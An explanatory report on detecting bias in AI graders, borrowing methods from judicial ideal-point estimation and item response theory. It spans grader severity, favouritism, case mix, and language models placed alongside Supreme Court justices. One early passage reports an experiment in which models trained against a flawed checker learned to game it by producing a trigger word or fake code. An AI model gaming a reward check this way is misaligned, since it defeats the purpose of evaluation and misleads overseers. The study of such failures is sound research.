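# Detecting bias in AI graders with methods from the study of judges

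## Why a grader's average score does not show its bias

An AI grader is a language model that scores or compares pieces of text, most often answers written by other language models. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Because this report compares AI graders with court judges, "judge" here means a human judge and "grader" means the model. The candidate is the model whose answers are being graded.

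A grader's scores depend on how good the answers were and how the grader tends to score. A high average may come from a lenient grader or from strong answers, and the average alone is not enough to determine which.

Political scientists have the same difficulty with judges. A judge who sends many defendants to prison may be harsh, or may have been assigned serious cases. Cope (2025), in *An Expert-Sourced Measure of Judicial Ideology*, traces attempts to quantify judges' behaviour back to the early-to-mid twentieth century. Scholars have counted votes, used the views of connected politicians, such as the president who appointed the judge, as a stand-in for the judge's own, or relied on outside observers. Vote-based methods are the natural ones to try on graders, because graders produce many verdicts.

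### What graders do, and which errors matter

A grader receives a prompt containing a question, one or more answers and some criteria. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical template for a single answer, in which the grader gives a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In a second template, the grader compares two answers and chooses the better one. Other graders return only a pass or a fail, and *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also lists rankings and written rationales as possible outputs.

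The form of a grader's judgment depends on its use. Choices between two answers are central to collecting preference data, which developers use to train models to give answers people like. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) distinguishes this use from rubric-based grading and feedback to students, which need a single absolute score. In health settings, graders check answers against criteria that experts wrote (*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, 2026). Some graders work inside running systems, and *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) trains small ones to approve or block each step as it happens.

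Most of these uses can absorb a good deal of random error, because random errors cancel when there are enough verdicts. Errors that always point the same way do not cancel. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five graders 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which human users had already voted, and asked how many verdicts it takes to settle which of two candidates the humans preferred. Two of the graders needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs of candidates with a clear human preference. A third, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, failed to settle on the human preference for 16 of the 23, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Luna was not especially erratic, since it returned the same verdict three times out of three on 81% of the items that Han and Kim repeated. Its preferences simply differed from those of the voters. (That does not make the voters right. The study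 measures closeness to the taste of the people who use one website.)

Adding graders reduces bias only if their preferences differ. According to *Decision System Engineering* (2026), averaging the scores of *k* graders divides the effect of a preference held by only one of them by *k*, but leaves the effect of a preference they all share unchanged.

A grader's bias matters more when the grader is used to train a model, because the model can adapt to the grader. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error random if, given whether the answer is truly right, it does not depend on the question or the answer, and systematic if it depends on some property of the answer, such as a keyword. A model can learn to exploit a systematic error, for example by producing the keyword, but it cannot exploit a random one this way. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted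 both kinds of error in a perfectly accurate checker for an arithmetic task and trained small language models against it. Moderate random errors slowed training but hardly changed final performance. When the checker wrongly accepted any output containing the word "Certainly", performance levelled off too low. When the word was "python", performance collapsed almost to zero, because the model learned to write imitation computer code with an arbitrary number at the end. The damage came from wrongful acceptance that the model could trigger at will. Another systematic error, wrongly rejecting correct answers in a certain format, only delayed learning.

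### The parts of a score

A simple model of a single score has four parts:

*score = answer quality − grader severity + grader-by-answer interaction + noise*

**Answer quality** is what the answer deserves under the stated criteria. Nobody observes it directly. If the only data are graders' scores, the best available estimate of quality is the score the graders agree on. Any preference that all the graders share, such as one for long answers, therefore becomes part of the estimate. Removing it requires an outside standard, usually human labels.

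**Severity** is a grader's tendency to score everything lower than other graders do, and leniency is the opposite. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve graders mark the same 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient averaged 30 points above the human marks and the most severe 189 below. Yet all twelve correlated about equally with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation, which people commonly use to choose a grader, could not have revealed this difference in severity because it stays the same when every score shifts by a constant amount.

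The **interaction** is whatever a grader adds to or takes from a particular answer beyond its usual severity. Some of it is idiosyncratic. Where it follows a pattern, so that one grader gives a kind of answer or a candidate more support than other graders do, it is **favouritism**. The comparison with other graders is essential, as *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows in a study of whether graders support candidates from their own model family. A grader may support its relatives more than other candidates because the relatives are better. The study therefore tests whether a related grader supports the same candidate more than unrelated graders do.

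**Noise** is the variation that remains when the same grader marks the same answer again under the same instructions.

If we average a grader's scores over enough answers, the noise shrinks to nearly nothing. This leaves the average quality of those answers, minus the grader's severity, plus its average interaction with them. The average quality depends on the **case mix**, the set of answers the grader happened to receive, with its share of easy, hard, good and bad ones. Case mix affects the grader's average even though it is not a property of the grader.

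Severity and favouritism are both biases, since both are systematic and both come from the grader. How much each matters depends on how the scores are used. Severity does harm when there is a pass mark. With the pass mark set at 600 points in Sunkavalli's data, 56% of all essays passed on the human marks but failed under one of the cheap graders. If a single grader compares two answers, a constant deduction applies to both and cancels out, but favouritism does not. This matters for a common experimental design. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses three graders to measure how far a chatbot's political stance shifts when a user reveals an identity or an opinion, and assumes that any bias in the graders stays roughly stable across conditions. That assumption is reasonable for severity, but it would fail if a grader reacted to the identities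 or opinions that the experiment varies.

Other authors define bias and noise differently. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, use "scoring bias" only for shifts in score that appear when the grading prompt changes and the answer stays the same. For instance, listing the score descriptions from 5 down to 1 instead of 1 up to 5 changed 24% of GPT-4o's scores on one set of answers. In the terms used above, such a change turns one grader into a slightly different one. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a digest of a book on human judgment, counts severity as a kind of noise ("level noise") and calls variation from day to day "occasion noise". Only occasion noise is noise as the formula defines it.

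### One gap, two explanations

Suppose grader A passes 70% of the answers it receives and grader B passes 50%. Both mark out of 100 with a pass mark of 50, and neither shows any noise or favouritism.

In the first set of facts, the two graders receive equally good batches of answers, with quality spread evenly from 0 to 100. Grader B's marks equal the true quality, so it passes the 50% of answers with a quality above 50. Grader A adds 20 points to every mark, so it passes the 70% with a quality above 30. The gap in pass rates comes entirely from the difference in severity.

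In the second scenario, both graders' marks equal the true quality. Grader A's batch comes from a strong candidate, and 70% of its answers are worth more than 50, compared with half in grader B's batch. The whole gap comes from this difference in case mix, and swapping the graders would not change any marks.

The two stories give the same pass rates, but they would give different ones if the graders swapped batches. In the first story grader A would still pass 70%, while in the second grader B would pass 70% because it would now have the better answers. Without a swap or something equivalent, we can't even tell which grader is stricter. Grader A might be stricter, requiring a quality of 60 for a pass, and still pass 70% because its batch is excellent.

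Case mix can also make the same grader look lenient on one test set and severe on another. Suppose a grader passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If half the answers in a test set are good, it passes 55%, which is too high. If nine in ten are good, it passes 83%, which is too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that, for given error rates, the pass rate is too high when the share of good answers is below a certain threshold and too low when it is above. In this example the threshold is two thirds. So comparing a grader's pass rate with the truth on one test set does not show whether its pass rate will be too high or too low on the next.

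### Judges and graders

AI grading closely resembles judging in court. The grader is like a judge, and each answer is like a case. A panel of graders is like an appellate panel, the group of judges (often three) who decide an appeal together. The test set is like the docket, the list of cases before a court.

When different judges sentence different defendants, differences in their sentences may come from the judges or from the cases. To separate the two, Partridge and Eldridge (1974), in *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study*, sent the same twenty case files to 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. In one case the sentences ran from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. Almost all the judges were relatively harsh in some cases and relatively mild in others. In terms of the formula, interaction and noise outweighed severity, so ranking the judges by average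 sentence would have missed most of the disagreement.

In a later survey, reported in *Sentence Decisionmaking* (1981), Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues asked federal judges across the United States to sentence sixteen hypothetical offenders. They divided the variation in prison terms into parts and measured each one. Sunkavalli divided the variation in the essay scores in the same way.

| Source of variation | Prison terms, 208 judges (Clancy and colleagues) | Essay scores, 12 graders (Sunkavalli) |
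|---|---|---|
| Case or answer (with essay topic) | 45% | 60.2% |
| Severity | 21% | 16.7% |
| Interaction | 34%, noise included | 15.3% |
| Noise | not measured separately | 7.8% |

The resemblance is weak evidence because the shares depend on how varied the cases were. Clancy and colleagues built their cases from opposite extremes (no criminal record or a long one, under $1,000 stolen or over $100,000), which enlarges the share due to the case. The table does show that the same breakdown works in both settings, and that severity is only part of what the decision-maker contributes in each.

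The empty cell in the table marks the first point where the comparison between judges and AI graders fails. Each judge sentenced each offender only once, so we can't separate a judge's settled view of a case from their mood at the time. An AI grader can mark the same answer as many times as the budget allows, and Sunkavalli had every grader mark every essay three times.

Judges on an appellate panel read one another's drafts, argue and sometimes trade concessions. AI graders on a panel vote separately unless a designer makes them exchange messages.

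A researcher can rerun a grader with one feature of the answer changed, which is the most useful difference between graders and judges. Partridge and Eldridge tried changing one feature in ten further cases. In one case, the defendant pleaded guilty in one version and went to trial in the other. They had to give each version to a different half of the judges, since a judge who had read the first version would remember it when reading the second. Graders carry no memory from one run to the next. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests of this type on the same graders, and the median 2026 model changed 9.7 more verdicts per 100 than chance would produce.

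These advantages are limited to experiments. A grader in a product scores whatever answers arrive, and scores each one once. When two companies publish pass rates, they have often used different graders on different answers. Their records are much more like court records than like Sunkavalli's grid, so methods developed for courts are still useful.

So far, research on AI graders has mostly come to these models indirectly, through educational testing, where examiners' severity is an old concern. Sunkavalli takes the full set of methods from studies of human essay markers. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, apply a model from the same tradition to nine language models that rate hate speech, and *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one to human and AI raters of summaries. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a model of the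 kind used for courts, placing 40 language models on a common scale with 16 Supreme Court justices, but the language models voted on cases in the role of justices and did not grade answers.

Research on courts asks four questions that also apply to graders. The first is what can be learned from votes alone. Patterns of agreement and disagreement can place judges on a scale, each at an estimated "ideal point". The second is how judges differ when their caseloads are comparable. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* relies on random assignment, which gives judges roughly similar cases if there are enough of them, and Anderson, Kling and Stith define disparity between judges as the difference in average sentences for such caseloads. The third is how panel members influence one another and how decisions depend on who gets a seat. The fourth is what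 researchers miss because of selection, since the cases that reach a judge, or the answers that reach a grader, are seldom a fair sample of those they want to draw conclusions about.

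## Estimating a judge's position from votes

Political scientists estimate a judge's ideal point from how often the judge agrees with colleagues in the same cases. The ideal point is the judge's most preferred outcome, expressed as a position on a line. For the US Supreme Court, the line usually runs from liberal to conservative, although the method doesn't require this.

### From preferences to probabilities

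Suppose an appeal can end in one of two ways. The court can affirm the lower court's decision, which leaves the law at point *a* on the line, or reverse it, which moves the law to point *r*. A judge whose ideal point is θ (theta) likes an outcome less the further it lies from θ. Martin and Quinn (2002), in *Dynamic Ideal Point Estimation via Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, assume that the loss grows with the square of the distance:

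*value of reversing = −(θ − r)² + noise*

*value of affirming = −(θ − a)² + noise*

The noise stands for everything about the case that the line leaves out. The judge votes to reverse if the first value is larger. Subtracting the second value from the first and multiplying out the squares gives:

*difference = (a² − r²) + 2(r − a)θ + noise*

Both squares contain a θ² term, and the two terms cancel. What remains is linear in θ. We can write α (alpha) for *a² − r²* and β (beta) for *2(r − a)*, and assume that the noise in the difference follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Then:

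*P(vote to reverse) = Φ(α + βθ)*

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(1) is 84% and Φ(2) is 98%.

θ belongs to the judge, while α and β belong to the case. α shows how strongly the case inclines a judge at zero towards reversal. β is the case's discrimination, meaning how strongly the case separates judges at different positions. It grows with the distance between the two outcomes. If β is positive, judges further to the right are more likely to reverse, and if it is negative they are less likely to. A judge exactly halfway between *a* and *r* is equally likely to vote either way.

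This formula comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that explain each response by a trait of the respondent and properties of the item. Test designers developed these models for exams, where θ is a student's ability and the items are questions. Some political scientists use a logistic curve instead of Φ, as Bafumi, Gelman and colleagues (2005) describe in *Practical Issues in Implementing and Understanding Bayesian Ideal Point Estimation*.

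### Three judges and four cases

Take three judges at −1, 0 and 1. The table gives the probability that each votes to reverse in four invented cases.

| Case | *a* | *r* | α | β | Judge at −1 | Judge at 0 | Judge at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| B | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.1% | 16% | 84% |
| C | −3 | −2 | 5 | 2 | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| D | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.2 | 42% | 50% | 58% |

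In case A the two outer judges almost always vote in opposite ways, and the middle judge is undecided. In case B the halfway point is 0.5, so the most likely result, at 71%, is that only the judge at 1 votes to reverse. In case C both outcomes lie far to the left of all three judges, so they all prefer the nearer one. In case D the outcomes are almost identical, so every vote is close to a coin toss.

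A researcher has only the votes and must infer the positions from them. With three judges, any divided vote leaves one of them alone. That judge can easily be an outer one, as in case B, but is seldom the middle one. For these three judges, the probability that the middle judge votes to reverse while both others affirm is never above 4/27, or about 15%, whatever the values of α and β. So a judge who is hardly ever alone over many divided cases probably sits between the other two. The more reliably two judges split, the further apart the estimates place them.

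Unanimous votes carry almost no information about judges' positions. Suppose all three judges vote to reverse. If α is 5 and β is 0, the formula predicts that result with near certainty whatever the judges' positions, so the vote fits every possible arrangement of them. Martin and Quinn leave out unanimous cases for this reason. They also point out that the best-fitting α for a unanimous case is infinite, so if these cases were kept, any assumption that holds α to a moderate value would distort the judges' estimated positions. They suspect that unanimity often comes from concern for the Court's legitimacy, which the formula leaves out.

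### Positions that move over time

Martin and Quinn applied this model to the US Supreme Court from 1953 to 1999. Their data cover 3,450 non-unanimous cases and 29 justices, of whom at most nine voted in any one case.

The estimation is Bayesian. It starts with a prior distribution for each unknown, which describes how plausible its possible values are before anyone looks at the votes. Combining the priors with the votes gives a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible the values are given the votes. A computer samples from the posterior by repeatedly drawing values for the hidden difference behind each vote, then for each case's α and β, then for each justice's positions, each time using the latest values of the other unknowns. After 200,000 rounds, the average of the draws for a position is the estimate of that position, and their spread measures the uncertainty.

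Martin and Quinn let justices' positions change over time by assuming that each justice's position in one term equals their position in the previous term plus a random step. The variance of the step controls how much movement the model allows. With a variance of zero, positions would never change, and with a very large variance, the model would estimate each term independently. They chose 0.1 for every justice except William O. Douglas. They had to use 0.001 for Douglas, which allows almost no movement, because he was so extreme and heard so few cases near the end of his career.

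They found that several justices did move. Hugo Black, Felix Frankfurter and Clarence Thomas became more conservative, while Thurgood Marshall, William Brennan, Harry Blackmun, John Paul Stevens and David Souter became more liberal. Blackmun, whom President Nixon appointed, began well to the right of centre and retired well to the left. The estimated probability that he stood further right in 1980 than in his first term is 0.00. Other justices stayed roughly where they were. The estimated probability that Potter Stewart stood further right in 1979 than in 1958 is 0.14, which is not low enough to establish a change.

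An earlier study by Epstein, Hoekstra, Segal and Spaeth looked for drift more simply, using each justice's percentage of liberal votes in civil liberties cases. That percentage depends on the mix of cases, so they subtracted the typical change across all the justices from one term to the next. They found trends for Earl Warren, Tom Clark and Lewis Powell but not for Marshall or Brennan. Martin and Quinn found trends for Marshall and Brennan but not for the other three. They attribute the difference to estimating α and β for every case, instead of applying one correction to a whole term, and to allowing for uncertainty.

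The estimated drift depends partly on the assumed variance of each step. Several justices still move clearly when the variance is 0.01, but at 0.001 most justices' positions are nearly constant. Allowing drift also improves predictions only slightly. Guessing "reverse" every time gets 63% of the votes right, the model with fixed positions gets 74%, and the model with moving positions gets 76%.

The Martin-Quinn Scores, a public data set that is now a standard resource, cover the terms from 1937 to 2021. They give every justice's estimated position in each term, the uncertainty of that estimate, and the probability that the justice was the median, who has four colleagues on either side when all nine sit.

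### What the votes cannot fix

Votes alone do not determine the numbers on the line, because several different sets of numbers give exactly the same probabilities.

The votes alone don't determine the scale's direction, zero point or spread. Reversing the sign of every θ and every β doesn't change the product βθ, so a conservative justice's score could be positive or negative. The three judges in the example could be at 9, 10 and 11 if we subtracted 10β from each α. Doubling every θ and halving every β doesn't change the probabilities either. Martin and Quinn use their priors to fix all three. They give nine justices starting positions based on their reputations, such as −3 for Douglas and 2.5 for Thomas, which fixes the direction. The other justices' priors centre on zero, and the prior variances set the spread.

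The model therefore measures the distance between judges and cannot measure anyone's distance from the correct law. A score of zero does not mean that a judge is neutral or right. If all nine justices misread a statute in the same way, the vote would be unanimous and Martin and Quinn would drop the case. The model would also miss a preference that all the graders on a panel share. If every justice moved to the right and the cases moved with them, the votes would look the same as before, so the estimates mainly show how justices moved relative to one another.

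The votes also do not determine what the line represents. Epstein, Martin and Quinn (2023), in *Measuring Political Preferences*, stress that the researcher has to decide this, and they list courts where the line is not left against right. On Estonia's Supreme Court, the main disagreement was over the proper scope of constitutional redress. On Norway's, it was over how far to defer to the government, and on the European Court of Human Rights, it was between activism and restraint. Choosing a name only once the line has been estimated is also risky. O'Hagan and Schein (2024), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, quote the political scientist John Gerring's complaint that defining concepts "backwards", starting with the method of measurement, encourages researchers to slap a familiar term onto a set of findings.

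### Objections and replies

With so few voters, the case parameters are hard to estimate, because each case adds two unknowns, α and β, and at most nine votes. The justices' positions are easier to estimate, because most justices vote in dozens of divided cases a term. The model also uses information from neighbouring terms. Martin and Quinn show that this makes the estimated positions almost always more precise than if each term were estimated separately. The drawback is clearest for Douglas, whose estimated path depends heavily on the assumption that it was nearly flat. A researcher studying graders could avoid much of this difficulty by adding more graders and more answers, which is impossible with a court.

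A more serious objection is that judges may disagree along several lines at once. Earlier scholars of the Supreme Court found two or three dimensions in the votes, and Epstein and colleagues cite a study of Catalonia's constitutional court in which the votes divided along two lines, conservative against progressive and Spanish against Catalan sovereignty. Martin and Quinn reply that one dimension captures most of what happens on the US Supreme Court. In separate work they found that about 93% of the cases from 1981 to 1985 fit on a single line. Their scores also track, to varying degrees, the justices' voting records in different areas of law. With fixed positions, the correlation is 0.86 in absolute value for civil rights cases but 0.60 for disputes between the states and the federal government. A researcher can add a second dimension to the model. In one case study in *How Not to Lie with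 Judicial Votes*, Ho and Quinn (2010) examine how many dimensions the Court's votes have. They argue that the measurements work best alongside a close reading of the case law.

Even with a single issue at stake, votes may not fit the formula. Because α + βθ is linear, the probability of voting to reverse can only rise or only fall along the line, so the formula cannot represent both ends voting together against the middle. This happens in Congress when a legislator on the far left opposes a bill because it does not go far enough, and so votes with the Republicans. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery (2020) report that a standard scaling of congressional votes placed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a member of the Democratic Socialists of America, among the most conservative Democrats in the House. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) offers a method that allows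 for such protest votes. For the 116th Congress, the method moves Ocasio-Cortez from close to the middle of the House to within about 3% of its left-hand edge. Two graders with opposite views could likewise look alike if one fails an answer for being too cautious and the other fails it for being too blunt.

Lerner, McCubbins and Renberg (2021), in *The efficacy of measuring judicial ideal points*, object that court cases are not much like test questions. On a well-made exam, an abler student is more likely to get each question right, so β is always positive. When Lerner and colleagues repeated Martin and Quinn's analysis, they found that the estimates of β differed in sign, although the theory requires them all to have the same sign. They also found that users of the scores almost always ignore these estimates. When they applied a correction and fitted the model again, some justices changed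 position, and in some terms a different justice became the median. This matters because many theories treat the median justice as the one who decides cases.

Part of this objection can be answered with algebra. The decision under review may be liberal or conservative, so "reverse" has no fixed political meaning on a court, and we should expect β to be positive in some cases and negative in others. Epstein and colleagues note that the coding of votes within a case is arbitrary. If we relabel "reverse" as "affirm" in one case, α and β change sign and the estimated positions stay the same. A mixture of signs is therefore not evidence of failure by itself. The advice to inspect β is still sound, because a case with β near zero gives almost no information about the judges' positions. If many cases are like that, the line is a poor summary of the court.

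Using positions estimated from votes to explain those same votes is circular. Epstein and colleagues suggest using the scores only for questions that don't involve explaining those votes, such as whether a judge's position has changed over time, or removing the cases of interest and estimating the positions from the rest. The model also assumes that judges vote for the outcome they prefer, but some may go along with colleagues to avoid the burden of dissenting. Martin and Quinn accept that if justices vote strategically, the scores describe their behaviour rather than their true preferences. This problem is smaller for graders that vote separately.

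### Justices and language models on one line

Political scientists have long used these methods to compare judges with other officials, such as legislators. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues extended the comparison to AI. They told 40 language models to pretend to be a Supreme Court judge and rule on 1,749 cases that the Court decided between 2006 and 2026. Each model had to choose one of the two sides or answer "Neither". Aldahoul and colleagues then combined the answers with the votes of the 16 justices who served during the period and estimated the positions of all 56 voters on a single line.

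They used the formula above without drift, so each justice has one position for the whole period. To fix the direction of the scale, they made Antonin Scalia's position positive and Ruth Bader Ginsburg's negative. Their chart shows 15 justices and 32 language models. It leaves out Sandra Day O'Connor, who voted in only 12 of the cases, and the language models that answered "Neither" more than half the time.

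Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito are at the conservative end, with John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy somewhat to their left. All the language models lie to the left of Roberts and Kennedy. GPT 5.4 Mini and GLM 5 Turbo are among those closest to the centre. Four others (Calme 3.3 3B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B) lie further left than Ketanji Brown Jackson, one of the Court's liberals.

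The obvious reading is that language models are liberal judges. Before accepting it, we need to know what the line measures.

### Ideology, inattention or agenda

The line summarises the most common disagreement in the data, and most of the data come from language models. Forty models answering 1,749 questions can supply up to 69,960 votes. The justices can supply at most about 13,000, because no more than nine sat on any case and 305 of the 1,749 cases have no recorded votes by individual justices. Those 305 cases can only help separate the language models from one another. The estimated line may therefore largely describe how language models differ, with Scalia and Ginsburg determining only which end we call conservative.

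The estimated order of the justices is somewhat suspect. Brett Kavanaugh, Amy Coney Barrett and Neil Gorsuch come out closer to the centre than Anthony Kennedy, although most observers of the Court consider Kavanaugh more conservative than Kennedy, whom he replaced.

Language models differ in how well they understand the question. Suppose that in many cases the capable models mostly choose the same side, perhaps because the arguments favour it or because they remember how the case came out, while weaker models choose more or less at random. The best single line could then run from the capable models to the erratic ones, even if politics had nothing to do with it. The four language models furthest to the left are all small. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest in the study, has about one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while large models have hundreds of billions.

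Aldahoul and colleagues ran a check that bears on this suspicion. They shuffled the order in which the possible answers appeared and measured how far each model's answers agreed across the different orders. On their scale, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. For Llama 3.2 1B the result depends on the kind of question:

| Type of question | Agreement across answer orders, Llama 3.2 1B |
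|---|---|
| Survey questions, 2022 | −0.01 |
| Survey questions, 2024 | 0.17 |
| Bills in Congress | −0.10 |
| Supreme Court cases | 0.96 |

The order of the options largely determined Llama 3.2 1B's answers on bills and surveys. The model again came out as one of the most liberal when Aldahoul and colleagues placed language models among members of Congress, but because of this order effect, that position means very little. On court cases its answers hardly depended on the order, so the order can't explain its liberal position there. The model could still have answered without careful thought, for example by favouring the label "Side A" or whichever party the case description presents more favourably, because changing the order of the options wouldn't remove either tendency.

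A voter's estimated position also depends on the agenda, the set of questions put to the voters. GLM 5 Turbo is one of the most conservative language models on court cases and bills, but one of the most liberal on the 2022 survey. Phi 3.5 MoE is one of the most liberal on bills and one of the most conservative on the survey. As a group, the models look strongly liberal on the survey, and all of them fall on the Democratic side. On court cases, their votes split almost evenly between the majority positions of the Democratic and Republican appointees, whereas justices vote with the majority of their own side about nine times in ten. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest that the political direction of a survey question is plain, while that of a court case description rarely is.

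Some of the reshuffling may come from the method. The researchers asked the models to act as a judge in one exercise, a member of Congress in another and a voter in the third, and used a different statistical technique each time. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) treats any estimated ideal point as a mixture of a true position and features peculiar to the source of the data. That description fits these results well if each model has a true position. Aldahoul and colleagues doubt that a model has a single true position. They describe a language model as having a range of possible responses that depend on its role and instructions, and interpret each estimate as the position a model expresses in a given role.

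Refusals add to the uncertainty. When the researchers reworded the survey instructions, GLM 5 Turbo took a side on only 19% of the questions on average. A position estimated from so few answers could change a great deal if the model answered the rest.

The safest conclusion is that these language models, in the role of a justice, did not vote like Scalia, Thomas or Alito. That does not make them liberal, because a voter who tossed a coin in every case would not vote like those justices either. The even split between the two groups of appointees fits random voting at least as well as it fits liberal conviction. To separate the explanations, a researcher could estimate α and β from the justices' votes alone, then place each language model on the resulting line, along with artificial voters that answer at random or always choose "Side A". If the artificial voters landed among the small models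 to the left of Jackson, positions in that part of the line would reflect inattention to the cases rather than liberal views.

### From voting to grading

In another part of the same study, language models graded text instead of deciding court cases. Three models (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral's Magistral) labelled chatbots' replies to 883 political questions as conservative, liberal or neutral. They agreed only moderately, averaging 0.38 between pairs, where 0 is again the level expected by chance. Aldahoul and colleagues combined the labels by majority vote and did not estimate a position for each grader.

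Applying this model to AI graders would mean treating each verdict as a vote. If the verdicts are passes and fails, the algebra stays the same but the interpretation changes, because "pass" has a fixed meaning that "reverse" lacks. If β is positive for every answer, θ measures leniency, and the model closely resembles the severity models borrowed from educational testing. A negative β would mark an answer that lenient graders tend to fail and severe ones tend to pass, a sign that the graders disagree about something other than how strict to be.

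## Models that separate a grader's severity from answer quality

Severity lowers every score a grader gives, while an ideal point makes some verdicts more likely and others less likely, depending on what is at stake in the case. Two equally severe graders can therefore still disagree about most answers.

Suppose four graders mark two answers of equal quality, one full of caveats and one blunt. The table gives invented probabilities of a pass.

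| Grader | Cautious answer | Blunt answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lenient | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Prefers caution | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| Prefers bluntness | 25% | 75% | 50% |

A model that gives each grader only a severity would single out the lenient grader but treat the other three as identical and their different preferences as noise. An ideal-point model would put the grader that prefers caution and the grader that prefers bluntness at opposite ends of a line, because β would be positive for the cautious answer and negative for the blunt one. It would fit the lenient grader poorly, because leniency requires β to have the same sign for both answers.

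### Why comparisons hide severity

Severity cancels out when a grader has to choose between two answers. The standard model for such choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

*ln(P(choose A) / P(choose B)) = quality of A − quality of B*

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, measured in logits. A severe grader subtracts the same amount from both qualities, so the difference between them does not change. The lenient grader in the example would choose the cautious answer half the time, as the neutral grader would.

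A grader's taste doesn't cancel out when it compares two answers. Going from 50% to 75% takes 1.10 logits, so the grader that prefers caution rates the cautious answer 1.10 logits above its real quality and the blunt one 1.10 below. If the two answers are equally good, this gap of 2.20 logits means the grader chooses the cautious one 90% of the time.

Graders do disagree when comparing answers. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four graders compare four candidates' summaries of 200 articles, two summaries at a time. The graders ranked the candidates in broadly similar orders, but on individual comparisons, agreement between pairs of graders ranged from 0.29 to 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Differences in taste can produce this disagreement, as can noise, but uniform severity can't. Some of it may also come from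 how readily each grader calls a tie, which the study allowed.

### The many-facet Rasch model

When graders score answers one at a time, severity affects the scores and researchers can estimate it. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, an item response model that educational testers use for human examiners:

*ln(P(score k) / P(score k − 1)) = quality − difficulty − severity − step k*

Each answer has a quality, each question or criterion has a difficulty, and each grader has a severity. The step term allows for the possibility that going from 4 to 5 can be harder than going from 3 to 4. If the only scores are pass and fail, there is just one step, and we can include it in the difficulty.

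When an answer's quality equals the difficulty, a grader with a severity of zero passes it with log-odds of 0, or 50% of the time. A grader that is 1.10 logits more lenient passes the same answer with log-odds of 1.10. That is odds of about three to one (*e*^1.10 ≈ 3), or about 75% of the time.

The same gap has a smaller effect on very good and very bad answers. Multiplying the odds by three raises a 90% chance of passing to 96%, and a 10% chance to 25%. The difference between two graders' pass rates therefore depends on the mix of answers they grade, while the difference in logits does not, provided the model is right.

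The model can also compare graders that marked different batches, as long as the batches overlap. If graders A and B share 100 answers, the model can use those answers to estimate the gap in severity and apply it to the rest. If no shared answers link two graders, either directly or through other graders, the model can't separate their severity from the quality of the answers they received.

### The graded response model

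The graded response model describes ordered scores in another way:

*P(score k or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (quality − threshold k)))*

Each threshold is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of scoring *k* or higher. The discrimination, *a*, is how sharply scores respond to quality. A severe grader has high thresholds throughout. If *a* is 2, raising every threshold by 0.55 lowers the log-odds by 1.10, which reduces a 75% chance of scoring *k* or higher to 50%. A grader that avoids extreme scores has outer thresholds that are far apart, and one that barely responds to quality has a low *a*. The basic Rasch model gives every grader the same discrimination.

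Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used the graded response model to test how much small changes to a prompt affect a grader. They ran seven graders on summaries, dialogues, chatbot answers and images. Each grader saw every prompt in four versions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. They fitted the model to one grader at a time, with a single quality value for each answer across all four versions and separate thresholds and discrimination for each version.

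They then calculated how much the spread of quality within each score varied between versions, and considered variation of up to 10% acceptable. No grader met this standard on every criterion. GPT-4o's variation was 5% when it scored the relevance of summaries, while GPT-4o mini's was 60% when it scored their fluency. Every grader's variation exceeded 10% on every image task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was always at least 100%.

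Choi and colleagues also compared the graders with people. On summaries, answers that people scored higher also had higher estimated quality for every grader, although the size of the increase varied by grader. On one image-editing task, estimated quality levelled off or fell as the human scores rose, which suggests that the graders and the people judged different things. Because Choi and colleagues fitted the model to each grader's scores separately, "quality" here means quality as that grader judges it, and the model cannot remove the grader's preferences from the estimate.

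### How much graders differ in severity

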